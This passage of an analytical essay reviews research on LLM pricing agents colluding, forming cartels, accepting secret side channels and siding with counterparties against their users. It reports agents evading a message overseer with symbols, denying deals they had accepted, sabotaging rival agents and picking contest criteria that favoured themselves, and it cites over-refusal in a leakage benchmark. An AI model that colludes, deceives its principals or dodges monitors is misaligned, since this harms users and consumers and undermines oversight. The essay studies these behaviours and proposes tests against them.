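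The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Under the researchers' demand formula, two competing sellers whose products each cost them 1.00 would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. Collusion could therefore profitably raise prices by at most about 31%, so a 20% rise in that market would be serious.

Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices. One version ended by telling the agent not to undermine profitability. The other reminded it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". In 21 runs of each version, agents given the first wording set substantially higher prices and earned close to a monopolist's profits. The reminder added no new information, since these agents also answered, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more. A shop owner could write either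 version without intending collusion, and a regulator would find nothing incriminating in either.

Each agent also wrote down plans for its next turn, which the researchers used to investigate the cause. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent set substantially higher prices than it had without the change, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. As the theory predicts, when one agent cut its price, the other tended to follow, and the reaction faded over several periods.

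GPT-4 is an old model, but Fish and colleagues report in an August 2026 version of their paper that the results also hold for GPT-5.2. Other models behave very differently. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compared nine model families in a two-seller market, using a collusiveness score on which negative values mean destructively low prices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and GPT-5 scored 0.56, while every open-source model scored below −0.4. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.72 with one set of instructions and 0.02 with another. The Claude results rest on only six runs, so the exact values are uncertain, but the difference between Haiku's two scores is another reason to test an agent with the instructions it will actually use.

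### When the sellers' agents can write to each other

An agent that negotiates by email can also email a competitor. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One opened by saying that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

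Without a private channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but matching prices alone don't establish it, because sellers of identical goods end up at the same price when they compete hard. In this game, that price would be close to 10. The account leaves out how far above 10 the agents' prices stayed. The explicit agreements on minimum prices are much clearer evidence of collusion.

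Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested the effect of chat in a market where buyers and sellers both submit offers. Five seller agents each had a cost of $80 per lot of metal, and five buyer agents each valued a lot at $100. In each of 30 rounds, the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. In some sessions, the sellers could message one another.

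| Condition for the sellers | Average trade price | Total seller profit |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | $87.71 | $613 |
| Chat | $90.52 | $451 |
| Chat, with an overseer reading the messages | $86.24 | $365 |
| Chat, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Chat, with both the overseer and the pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Chat led sellers to ask for higher and more similar prices, but did not increase their profits. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests roughly 80 trades without chat and 43 with it, out of a possible 150. Buyers paid more for what they bought and missed many purchases that would have benefited both sides. Estimated profits were higher without chat, but the estimates are imprecise and the difference may not be real.

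The overseer scored the sellers' messages for signs of collusion. After the worst score, the market limited every seller to five characters per message. Some sellers kept communicating with single symbols such as "~" and "↓", which may have meant "hold" and "lower", but prices still fell. The benefit disappeared when the sellers' instructions included a chief executive's warning that the agent would be "decommissioned" if it failed to keep healthy margins. A firm that puts such a threat in its agent's instructions could undermine its own compliance department's efforts to prevent collusion.

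These prices are weaker evidence of collusion than they look. With five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would balance supply and demand. The researchers treat the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price, but $96 is also within that range and may partly reflect stubborn bargaining. They acknowledge that sellers under pressure may simply have been more reluctant to lower their prices. The messages and the convergence of asking prices are better evidence.

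### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email each other.

| Models tested | Number of runs | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 in the Arena | Fable 5 started every cartel; Opus 4.8 accepted invitations; GPT-5.5 never did |
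| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 each in other business simulations | Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 runs, Opus 4.8 in 4 |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 in the Arena | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 in the Arena | None of the three colluded |

The first two rows come from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the third from a report by the business magazine Inc. Russia, and the last from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). With numbers this small, a gap as wide as 9 against 4 would appear about one time in ten even if Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had the same underlying tendency to collude. Collusion also hasn't risen or fallen steadily from one Claude model to the next. Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than earlier Claude models, Opus 5 was in one every time, and Opus 5.5 avoided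 them. A firm therefore can't assume that its agent will treat competitors the same way after a model update.

Some of these cartels affected prices in the simulation. In one case in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the agent agreed to coordinate and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. The agent also often threatened a price war if others didn't keep to the agreed price, making explicit the threat that was implicit in the two-dealer example.

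The agents also undercut the prices they had agreed on. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors not to sell drinks below $2.15, when a bottle cost them $1.50, and then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the cut, and Sol complained about Opus 5 to the simulation's management. The undercutting had saved customers only one cent a bottle, although such cheating is supposed to protect them from cartels.

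Some models also noted that they were in a simulation, or that its rules did not forbid coordination, so the tests may exaggerate what the same agents would do in a real shop. But Fable 5 called price-fixing illegal and unethical and later proposed it in the same run, so an agent's ability to state the rule is weak evidence that it will follow it.

### When competitors use the same model

Two firms that buy their pricing agents from different companies may still be using the same underlying model. Copies of a model often make similar choices without consulting each other. In a coding experiment that Anthropic describes in the same study, 18 of 30 agents that started together picked the same name for their branch of the project. Two dealers who ask the same model what to charge may likewise get the same answer, and if that price is high, both benefit.

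Cao and Hu modelled how this could develop when two sellers take their prices from the same language model. The model starts with some tendency to recommend high prices, and its developer retrains it on how well its recommendations performed. When it recommends a high price to both sellers, both do well, and retraining strengthens the tendency. When its answers vary a lot, it often recommends a low price to one seller and a high price to the other, and the seller with the low price wins the customers.

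In their model, prices always end up competitive if the answers follow the leaning only loosely. If the answers follow it more closely than a certain threshold, either high or low prices can persist, and the initial leaning determines which. Companies often choose settings that make an agent's answers consistent, for good reasons such as reliability, but according to the model those settings also make collusion more likely.

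This is theoretical and depends on the developer retraining the model on the sellers' results. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, prices rose even though the agents' queries did not feed into the model's training. Sharing a model is a reason to look more closely at a market, but sellers can collude without sharing one.

### What makes collusion fall apart

Most of these experiments have similar agents compete under simplified conditions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the sellers differ. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model, and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level.

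| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on competitors' prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
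| One larger and one smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The collusion condition explains several of these results. The researchers set each agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit. A short-sighted seller has a low discount factor and gains more by undercutting. One such seller is enough to weaken the arrangement, because every member has to find colluding worthwhile. The agent with less data couldn't see its competitor's past prices, so it couldn't reliably detect a price cut or credibly threaten to punish one.

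Differences in model size didn't prevent collusion. The larger model settled on a high price and the smaller one followed, though this took much longer. A regulator shouldn't assume that a market is safe from collusion just because a big retailer has a better agent than a small shop.

The jump to 36% with three sellers is puzzling, since collusion should get harder as sellers join. It may be partly because the increase is measured from the competitive price, which a third seller lowers, leaving more room for prices to rise above it. Under Fish and colleagues' demand formula, the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices grows from about 31% with two sellers to about 46% with three. The drop at four and five sellers is too large to explain this way, and with five, the agents never sustained collusion during the experiment.

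Communication may explain why that seems to conflict with Anthropic's game, which had up to eight agents. Anthropic's clearest evidence comes from agents with a private channel, which they could use to agree on a price. Five sellers that can't talk probably can't agree on one. The models also differed, which may be part of the explanation. Adding sellers seems to protect buyers fairly well when the agents can't communicate, and much less when they can.

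The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. However, *Sticky Collusion* (2026), which reviews work on breaking up collusion, describes a simulated market in which a rule found only in the agents' instructions was unreliable, while an enforced rule worked. A firm should include the instruction because it is easy to add, but should also block its pricing agent from messaging competitors.

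### Which real markets resemble the experiments

The Fish and Keppo experiments most closely resemble markets in which a few sellers post public prices for similar goods and change them often, such as petrol stations or sellers of a popular product on an online marketplace. There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. Keppo and colleagues cite research by Assad and others, which found that margins rose only when all the local competitors had adopted pricing software. That fits the idea that one seller with different software can disrupt collusion. Fish and colleagues cite a finding that firms that adopted AI pricing saw their markups grow faster. This is harder to interpret, because a firm can also raise its markup by learning which customers will pay more.

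Used-car dealers advertise a price but offer the real discount in a private email that no competitor sees. If dealers agree to charge 10,000, one of them can advertise that price and secretly sell for 9,000, and the others will struggle to prove it. Collusion is therefore hard to sustain, and a buyer's agent that bargains privately with many dealers is more valuable than one that compares advertised prices.

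A buying service could accidentally weaken that protection. Dealer grades like CarEdge's, which draw on the quotes its agents collect, help buyers avoid expensive dealers. But if a service quickly published individual quotes with the dealers' names, dealers could use them to see who was undercutting the others. Averages, or quotes several months old, would give buyers much of the benefit with less of that risk.

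The vending machines and the metal auction resemble markets in which sellers' agents can communicate freely with each other. Most shops don't operate this way now, but a general-purpose agent with an email account can contact other sellers' agents unless someone prevents it. Sellers can also avoid competition without fixing any price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms' agents chose how much of several products to make, and ended up dividing the products among themselves. If one dealer's agent stops stocking pickups and another stops stocking family cars, each has a small monopoly, and comparing their prices for the same model would not show that they had stopped competing.

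### When the buyers' agents collude

When users are selling, the danger is collusion among buyers. Suppose a service auctions five users' cars each month to five dealers. Each car is worth 10,000 to every dealer, and each owner will accept 8,000. If the dealers' agents compete, the bids should approach 10,000. If they take turns winning at 8,000 while the others bid less or stay out, each dealer gains 2,000 a month and each owner gets nearly 2,000 less for the car.

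This is the five-dealer example in reverse. An agent that bids 8,010 in every auction can win all five cars and gain almost 10,000, but then the others start bidding competitively. The threshold is again 0.8. In first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, Fish and colleagues found results similar to their pricing results. Their agents didn't need to meet secretly, because an agent can avoid bidding wars for the same reason it avoids price wars between sellers.

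An owner can set a higher minimum price, and the service can invite bidders from outside the usual group. The service can also stop telling bidders who else bid and how much, so that a colluding group can't identify and punish members who break its agreement.

A deployer can create a bidding group without meaning to. If two customers of the same buying service want the same car, two copies of one agent will bid for it. If those copies share information, they could work together to keep the price down at the seller's expense, or the service could quietly decide which customer gets the car. Keeping the two users' limits and bids separate avoids both problems.

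### What competition law can reach

Cartel law usually requires some kind of agreement. In the US, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. British and EU law also cover "concerted practices", in which competitors reach no formal agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of competing. A dealer who sees a competitor's advertised price of 10,000 and independently decides to match it normally breaks none of these rules, even if both expect the high price to last.

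This makes the Fish experiment a hard case. Its agents raised prices almost as effectively as a cartel, but they exchanged no messages and nobody told them to cooperate. The vending machine agents are an easier case because they wrote their agreements down. If a real firm's agent promised a competitor not to sell below $2.15, the emails would be powerful evidence, although courts may still have to decide when an agent's promise counts as the firm's. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal enforcement at the US Justice Department, as saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance," so prosecutors are unlikely to be sympathetic to firms that blame their agents.

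If the law were extended to prohibit software that threatens to punish price cuts, a regulator who searched code for such threats could still miss some of the harm, because high prices can arise without them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves this in a model where one seller uses a learning algorithm that is guaranteed, over time, to do about as well as the best single price would have done in hindsight. A second seller then chooses its prices to earn as much as it can against that algorithm. Prices end up close to the monopoly level, even if the second seller never reacts to the first. *Sticky Collusion* mentions a contrary result, in which one participant using this kind of strategy breaks collusion up, so the outcome seems to depend on how the others choose their prices.

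Recent American measures focus on competitors sharing data or software, which is easier to find. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the Justice Department accused it of basing those recommendations on confidential data from competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' non-public data when its software sets a rent, and to train its models on such data only when it is at least 12 months old. Without admitting wrongdoing, it also agreed to accept a monitor and to remove or redesign features that aligned competitors' prices or limited price cuts.

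Keppo and colleagues see support for this approach in their experiment, where limited data cut the price rise from 22% to 7%. The support is only partial, because they took data away from one of two sellers, while the settlement restricts confidential data for all of RealPage's customers. The settlement also does not restrict public prices, which were all that the agents in the Fish experiment needed.

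California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to a "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another business into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff doesn't have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. Two dealers who rent the same language model and feed it each other's advertised prices might well be using a common pricing algorithm, but neither prohibition would seem to apply to them without a conspiracy or coercion.

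In 2016, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined Trod, an online poster seller that had agreed with a competitor that neither would undercut the other on Amazon, and had used repricing software to carry out the agreement. This was an ordinary cartel case because people had made the agreement. In a 2018 working paper on pricing algorithms, the CMA regarded competitors' use of the same supplier's algorithm as a more immediate risk than software that learns to collude by itself. That view was sensible at the time, but the paper predates agents that need no training and can write to each other.

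These rules don't cover independent agents that reach high prices by watching public ones. Before any harm occurs, regulators can require firms to test pricing agents against copies of themselves and against other models, and can restrict channels and data that help competitors coordinate more than they help customers. These options are better than prohibiting high prices as such, which would require courts to decide what every product should cost.

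### What to check in a market

Someone who deploys or regulates these agents can start by examining the conditions they operate under, then run statistical tests on price records once there are enough deals to analyze.

| Feature | More worrying | Less worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sellers | Two or three | Five or more, with no way to communicate |
| Visibility of prices | Competitors see every real price at once | Private discounts, or delayed averages |
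| Speed of response | Agents can match a cut within minutes | Prices stay fixed for weeks |
| Communication | Agents can message competitors | The firm blocks such messages and keeps logs |
| Software | Every seller uses a similar language model | Some prices come from people or different kinds of software |
| Goals | All the agents maximise long-run profit | Some sellers need quick sales |
| Shared data | One supplier pools confidential prices | Each seller uses only its own records and public prices |
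| Entry | New sellers can't easily join | Buyers' agents can find new sellers quickly |
| Orders | Small and regular | Large and occasional |

The last row shows how buyers can weaken collusion themselves. In the earlier example, two dealers each earn 2,000 a month. If their monthly discount factor is 0.9, a dealer who undercuts gains about 2,000 now but loses future profits worth 2,000 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9), or 18,000, so each holds the price. But if a buying service combines its users' requests into a single order for 20 cars, a dealer who wins the whole order at just under 10,000 a car earns about 20,000 more than one who shares it equally. That gain alone exceeds the 18,000. A more patient dealer would undercut only for a larger order.

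A firm can also test its own pricing agent before release. It builds a simulated market with known costs and demand, which makes the profit-gain index easy to calculate, and runs the agent against copies of itself, other models and a simple program that always undercuts. It then forces one seller to cut its price for a single round. In a competitive market, the other sellers should match the cut if that is profitable, and have no reason to raise their prices together afterwards. If they cut sharply and then return to the old high price, the agents are probably punishing the cut, and the firm should change their instructions or the data they see and repeat the test.

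## Checking whether the agent sides with the counterparty

Competition among dealers helps a user only if the user's agent takes advantage of it. Suppose a dealer would sell the car for 9,000, and the user's agent knows this or could find out with one more message. If the agent agrees to 9,600 because of some understanding with the dealer's agent, the user loses 600 however hard the dealers compete.

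### The side deal in economic theory

Economists studied this problem long before software could negotiate. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper that Tirole published in 1986, analyses arrangements with three levels: a principal, a supervisor who sees things the principal can't, and a party the supervisor is supposed to check. One of its examples is an investor, a broker and a firm. A user, her agent and a car dealer fit the same pattern, because the agent learns what terms the dealer will accept and the user relies on what the agent tells her.

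In Tirole's main example, a production engineer at a factory samples a worker's output and reports how many pieces are faulty. If the owner can see every payment between the two, she can get the truth cheaply by paying the engineer a fixed wage, which gives him no reason to lie. If the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the engineer reports fewer faults and they share the gain. In the extreme case, where the owner can see only that the goods arrived, the engineer's reports become worthless and she wouldn't hire him.

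Tirole doesn't need a penalty to make this point, but adding one gives a simple condition. Let *G* be the gain that the two can share, *q* the chance that someone catches them, and *F* the penalty for the agent. A side deal is possible when

*G* > *q* × *F*

Raising the price of the car from 9,000 to 9,600 gives the dealer and the agent 600 to divide. With a 10% chance of detection, only a penalty above 6,000 deters them. If detection also cancels the sale, their expected gain drops to 540 and the threshold to 5,400. Either way, the penalty would have to exceed half the price of the car. If the sale stands, raising the chance of detection to 50% lowers the threshold to 1,200, which is a more realistic sum to collect.

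An agent can take a payment from the counterparty without lying to its user. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish a supervisor who misreports what he found from one who is paid to stop looking. A buyer's agent of the first kind knows that the dealer would accept 9,000 but tells the user that the dealer's lowest price was 9,600. An agent of the second kind never asks how low the dealer would go and tells the user nothing false.

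Neither party to a secret payment can go to court if the other breaks its word. Tirole argues that long relationships enforce these deals instead, since someone who cheats loses future favours. He sees this as a reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

An AI agent usually has no bank account and nothing to spend a bribe on, so something else must lead it to side with the dealer. It could be an advantage the other agent offers, a habit formed over repeated dealings, a shared origin, or an agreeable manner acquired in training. The evidence for these varies a lot, and most of it comes from settings very unlike a car sale.

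### When another agent offers an advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered twelve language models an unfair advantage and recorded whether they took it. The models played two games in groups of four. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down, claim that they match a target card and can challenge the previous player's claim. In Cleanup, they pick apples from an orchard that stops producing unless someone keeps the river clean. A player could accept a private channel to one other player, or strategic hints that only the two of them would see. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Both players had to agree before they received it, and refusing carried no penalty.

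Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. The researchers then described the same tools in neutral words, keeping them private and exclusive but dropping the language about unfairness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. When only their public report was visible, some recent models denied an acceptance that was on record.

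A dealer's agent has no reason to call its own offer unfair, and would more likely suggest a direct line between the two agents "to save everyone time". If a deployer tests its agent only with openly crooked offers, the agent could therefore get a perfect score and the deployer would learn very little. The denials are also a reason not to rely on asking an agent whether it made a side deal.

The instructions mattered for some models. When the researchers removed the order to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still took the channel every time. None of the eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, changed its answer. Raising ethical concerns in the offer worked better. It cut acceptance to between 0% and 16% among the larger models, but three of the four smallest still accepted more than half the time.

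The researchers let the four smallest models continue playing, using the tools. In Liar's Bar, partners with a private channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their scores rose from about 10 points a game to 32. Nearly three quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. The equivalent in a car sale would be a buyer's agent that stops questioning the dealer's claims about other interested buyers.

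A side deal also needs two willing parties. GPT-4.1 always accepted the hints, but it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time and Claude refused, so only 3% of those offers led to an alliance. An honest agent on the user's side is enough to block any side deal the dealer's agent proposes.

These players weren't working for anyone, though. Their goal was to win, the secret tools helped them win, and the losers were their rivals. A buyer's agent told to get a low price doesn't advance that goal by helping the dealer. The experiment is good evidence that models will enter secret arrangements but much weaker evidence that they will betray a user. It is more relevant to betrayal if a deployer scores its agents on how many deals they close or how fast, because those agents can score better by giving in to the dealer.

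### When the agents have dealt with each other before

Side deals between people depend on repeated dealings, so an obvious remedy is to end the reward or replace one of the partners. *Sticky Collusion* tested both remedies on pairs of AI agents.

Each agent inspected some code for bugs, then decided whether to accept the other's work. The rule allowed an agent to accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log. But the logs were 2,000 to 24,000 characters long and the agents could send each other only 200 characters at a time, so they could obey the rule only by rejecting. A verdict earned 10 points if it matched the true quality of the partner's work, and accepting usually earned more points than rejecting. An episode counted as collusion when both agents accepted despite the rule. Once a pair had colluded twice, the researcher saved its history and restarted it from that point with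 one thing changed. The researcher collected 15 such histories from each of the three models.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the reward continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stopped, and the agents knew | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| A 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| A 10-point penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
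| A newcomer replaced one agent; the reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A newcomer replaced one agent; the reward continued | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents lost their memory; the reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.*

Pairs that had never earned a reward never colluded, so the reward started the behaviour. Removing the reward mostly didn't stop the collusion. Collusion fell from 83% to 56% for GPT-6-Luna, but the drop wasn't consistent enough across histories to rule out chance.

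When the reward had stopped, replacing one partner appeared to end collusion completely only because the newcomer always refused. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its decisions, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept as well. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion re-formed within five episodes in half of the runs that kept one old partner, compared with 2 of 15 runs in which both agents were new. Collusion also came back in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was based on a different model.

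The penalty doesn't fit the formula for a side deal well. Detection was certain, and if wrongly rejecting good work earned nothing, a 10-point penalty only cancelled the 10-point gain. A larger penalty might have had more effect. But for GPT-6-Luna, the same penalty worked far better with a message explaining the violation, which wouldn't happen if agents simply added up gains and losses.

Two remedies did work. Erasing both agents' whole memory ended the collusion every time, while erasing only one part of it left some collusion in eight of the nine combinations tested. The other was to make the rule possible to follow. The researcher told the agents that complete logs now fitted through the channel, then planted faulty work, which the agents accepted in only 2 of 135 cases.

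In one respect, this is less like a car sale than the card game was, because the two agents had no opposing interests and no user lost money. The researcher thinks it is reasonable for an agent to start accepting summaries under an impossible rule, and objects only if it continues after the reason has gone. He also tried two market games, but new agents in them didn't start out competing, so he couldn't separate lasting collusion from ordinary habit. In the closest parallel in a purchase, a user tells her agent to buy only after seeing a car's full service history, but the dealer's website cuts off long attachments. An agent that gets used to the dealer's summaries might accept them for the next car too. The deployer should fix the attachment limit or let the agent report that it can't comply.

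When an agent deals with the same counterparties repeatedly, the deployer can start a new instance for each negotiation, much as governments rotate civil servants. But a new instance loses useful knowledge, such as which dealers add hidden fees. The deployer could keep such facts in a database and discard the old conversations, but it should test whether that is enough to stop collusion. DeepSeek's agents continued to collude in every episode after the researcher deleted their past chat.

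### When both agents run on the same model

People often favour members of their own group, and it would be worrying if copies of a model favoured each other.

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put 9 to 25 agents from several model families into games where they had to agree on a leader or on whom to remove. No agent gained by favouring its own family. The researchers scored how closely the groups that formed matched the families, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.76 when the agents could see each other's family, and from 0.02 to 0.08 when they could not.

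When the family labels were shuffled, agents grouped by the false labels, and arbitrary colours divided them too. Shared origin had almost no effect in these games unless agents were told about it.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) measured something closer to persuasion in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. Each model saw seven others give the same wrong answer to a question with a known answer, then answered it. Across twelve models, the model switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the others had no labels, 16.4% when they were labeled as its own family, and 6.9% when they were labeled as another family. The same-family increase wasn't statistically significant, largely because of one unusual model. When the models reasoned before answering, the effect of family labels mostly disappeared.

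Neither study involved bargaining, so they don't show whether a shared label would change a price, or by how much. As a precaution, the deployer can easily remove the other agent's model name from the messages its own agent reads. A dealer's agent can also claim to run on the same model when it doesn't, and Del Giudice and colleagues' false labels had nearly as much effect as true ones.

### When the agent gives way to everyone

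The best evidence from a setting like a real negotiation concerns a less dramatic explanation than siding with the counterparty, which is that the agent gives in to it. Li and Shi tested 13 models with a benchmark in which an agent has private instructions from a user and a counterparty tries to get information or concessions out of it. Nine models did fairly well, causing harm in no more than about 20% of cases. On new test items, these nine still leaked something they should have withheld in 18% of conversations and revealed a private limit in 9%.

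Three other models hardly leaked because they refused too much, including legitimate requests from their own users, such as summarising the user's notes about a sale. Li and Shi tried seven loyalty rules and trained smaller models to follow them, but models that leaked less also refused more. A car buyer needs an agent that keeps her budget private but still tells the dealer which car she is interested in.

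Li and Shi blame the leaks on sycophancy. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training the same model with and without a reward for deference. When the other side is an AI agent, there may also be a more specific cause. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under another agent's direction helped make them defer to other agents. OpenAI reached this view after its agents jointly attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. An agent that has learned to defer to other agents could be a poor choice for negotiating with a dealer's agent.

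Training an agent to resist counterparties also has risks. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed Claude's lying and cartel-forming in a simulated business partly to training meant to help it resist hostile agents. Such training could make an agent better at resisting pressure from a dealer but also more willing to fix prices with competitors.

An agent has sided with a counterparty only if it gives that counterparty what it would refuse to comparable others. An agent that concedes to every seller is a weak bargainer, which the mock deals described earlier will reveal.

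### A truce that the users did not agree to

Agents can also give up their users' interests while behaving politely. In the study that included the pricing game with private channels, Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions. Each had to convert the same software into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each model, and each run lasted up to four hours.

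The agents soon concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and began sabotaging each other's work and locking each other out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of those one agent had won by force before backing down. In many of the peaceful endings, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in.

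In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers handed the project to the winner. The agent working in Rust had looked for criteria that would seem neutral but still favour Rust, reminding itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

Anthropic counts how the runs ended, not how many users got what they asked for. The three users' instructions conflicted, so at most one could be carried out in full. After a contest, one user's instruction prevailed and the other two agents abandoned theirs without asking anyone. When the agents stopped and called for a human, nobody had the finished work yet, but the people concerned could still decide what to do.

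This was a dispute over shared software between copies of one company's model, and continuing it would have hurt everybody. A buyer and a dealer can walk away, but the contest has a close equivalent in bargaining. The dealer's agent checks that a valuation website gives a price of 9,600, then proposes that both sides accept whatever price the site gives. The buyer's agent agrees because an outside standard sounds fair, and drops its instruction to try for less than 9,000. Both agents are courteous, but the user pays 600 more than that figure.

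### Where cooperation becomes collusion

A negotiating agent has to cooperate with the counterparty to some degree, since a deal requires cooperation. Zeng and Rudzicz use a definition under which collusion raises the members' gains and lowers everyone else's. When applied to the user's own agent, this definition leaves open what the user's loss should be measured against. If the baseline is what she would have had if the counterparty had given in, nearly every concession counts as a loss.

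*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on their users' behalf, records a breach of loyalty when the agreement is worse for the user than their reservation price. This catches an agent that spends 10,500 against a limit of 10,000, but misses one that makes a corrupt deal at 9,600.

An agent sides with the counterparty when the two coordinate, this leaves the user worse off than if the agent had bargained only for her, and she did not accept that loss in advance with a fair idea of its size. All three conditions are necessary. An agent that gets a poor deal without coordinating may just be a weak negotiator. If coordination doesn't leave the user worse off, she has nothing to complain about, and if she knowingly accepted the loss, the agent is doing what she asked.

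She can consent without approving every move. By asking an agent to haggle, she authorises ordinary concessions, such as raising an offer from 8,800 to 8,900 to get the dealer to come down, but not revealing her limit as a favour or no longer writing to other dealers. A line in the deployer's terms saying that the agent "may cooperate with counterparties" isn't enough either, because she can't tell from it what she might lose.

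The user's consent must also rest on true information. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* notes when an agent asks its principal to approve an amount that the counterparty hasn't offered, but treats this as a lapse in candour, not a breach. That is too lenient for judging consent. If a dealer has offered 9,300 and the agent tells the user that the dealer's final price is 9,600, her approval isn't valid consent.

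An agent may offer more than it has to in order to build goodwill with the counterparty, and this may be good bargaining. For example, an agent buying a car worth 10,000 to the user might offer the dealer 9,100 instead of 9,000. The user then gains 900 instead of 1,000 if the dealer accepts, so if the lower offer has an 80% chance of succeeding, the higher one is better for her once its chance exceeds about 89%. The extra 100 might also get her better treatment when the car needs repairs. But if the goodwill benefits the deployer's later customers instead, she is paying for their discounts, and the agent needs her permission.

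Some people in Anthropic's office market wanted friendly bargaining, and many car buyers would feel uncomfortable pushing a small dealer for the lowest price. If the user asks for a fair price and understands that this might cost her a few hundred, an agent that proposes 9,000 when it could have got 8,600 is serving her well. Proposing 9,600 would go beyond what she asked for. When her instruction is vague, the agent can ask how much she is willing to give up.

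**Unrequested fairness.** Now suppose the agent proposes 9,000 on its own initiative because an even split seems right. Even if it means well, it has given away 400 of the user's money. Society is better off with agents that negotiate by decent methods than with ruthless ones, and a user has no claim to an agent that lies or threatens, so she loses nothing she was entitled to when it refuses. But refusing to deceive the dealer is different from giving him her money. A deployer that wants its agents to propose even splits can say so before people sign up, with an example of what it might cost, so that those who prefer a tougher agent can go elsewhere.

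Suppose a buyer's agent and a dealer's agent run on the same model and agree on a price of 9,000 after two messages. They may have reasoned alike and saved everyone time, so the speed alone isn't evidence of a problem. How they reached the price matters. Suppose they had instead agreed to state their true limits and split the difference, but the dealer had told his agent to claim a minimum of 8,600. The buyer's agent honestly gives her maximum as 10,000, so she pays 9,300, which is 300 more than if the dealer's agent had also been honest. Unless she had approved that kind of openness, her agent's disclosure fails the criterion.

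### How to test for it

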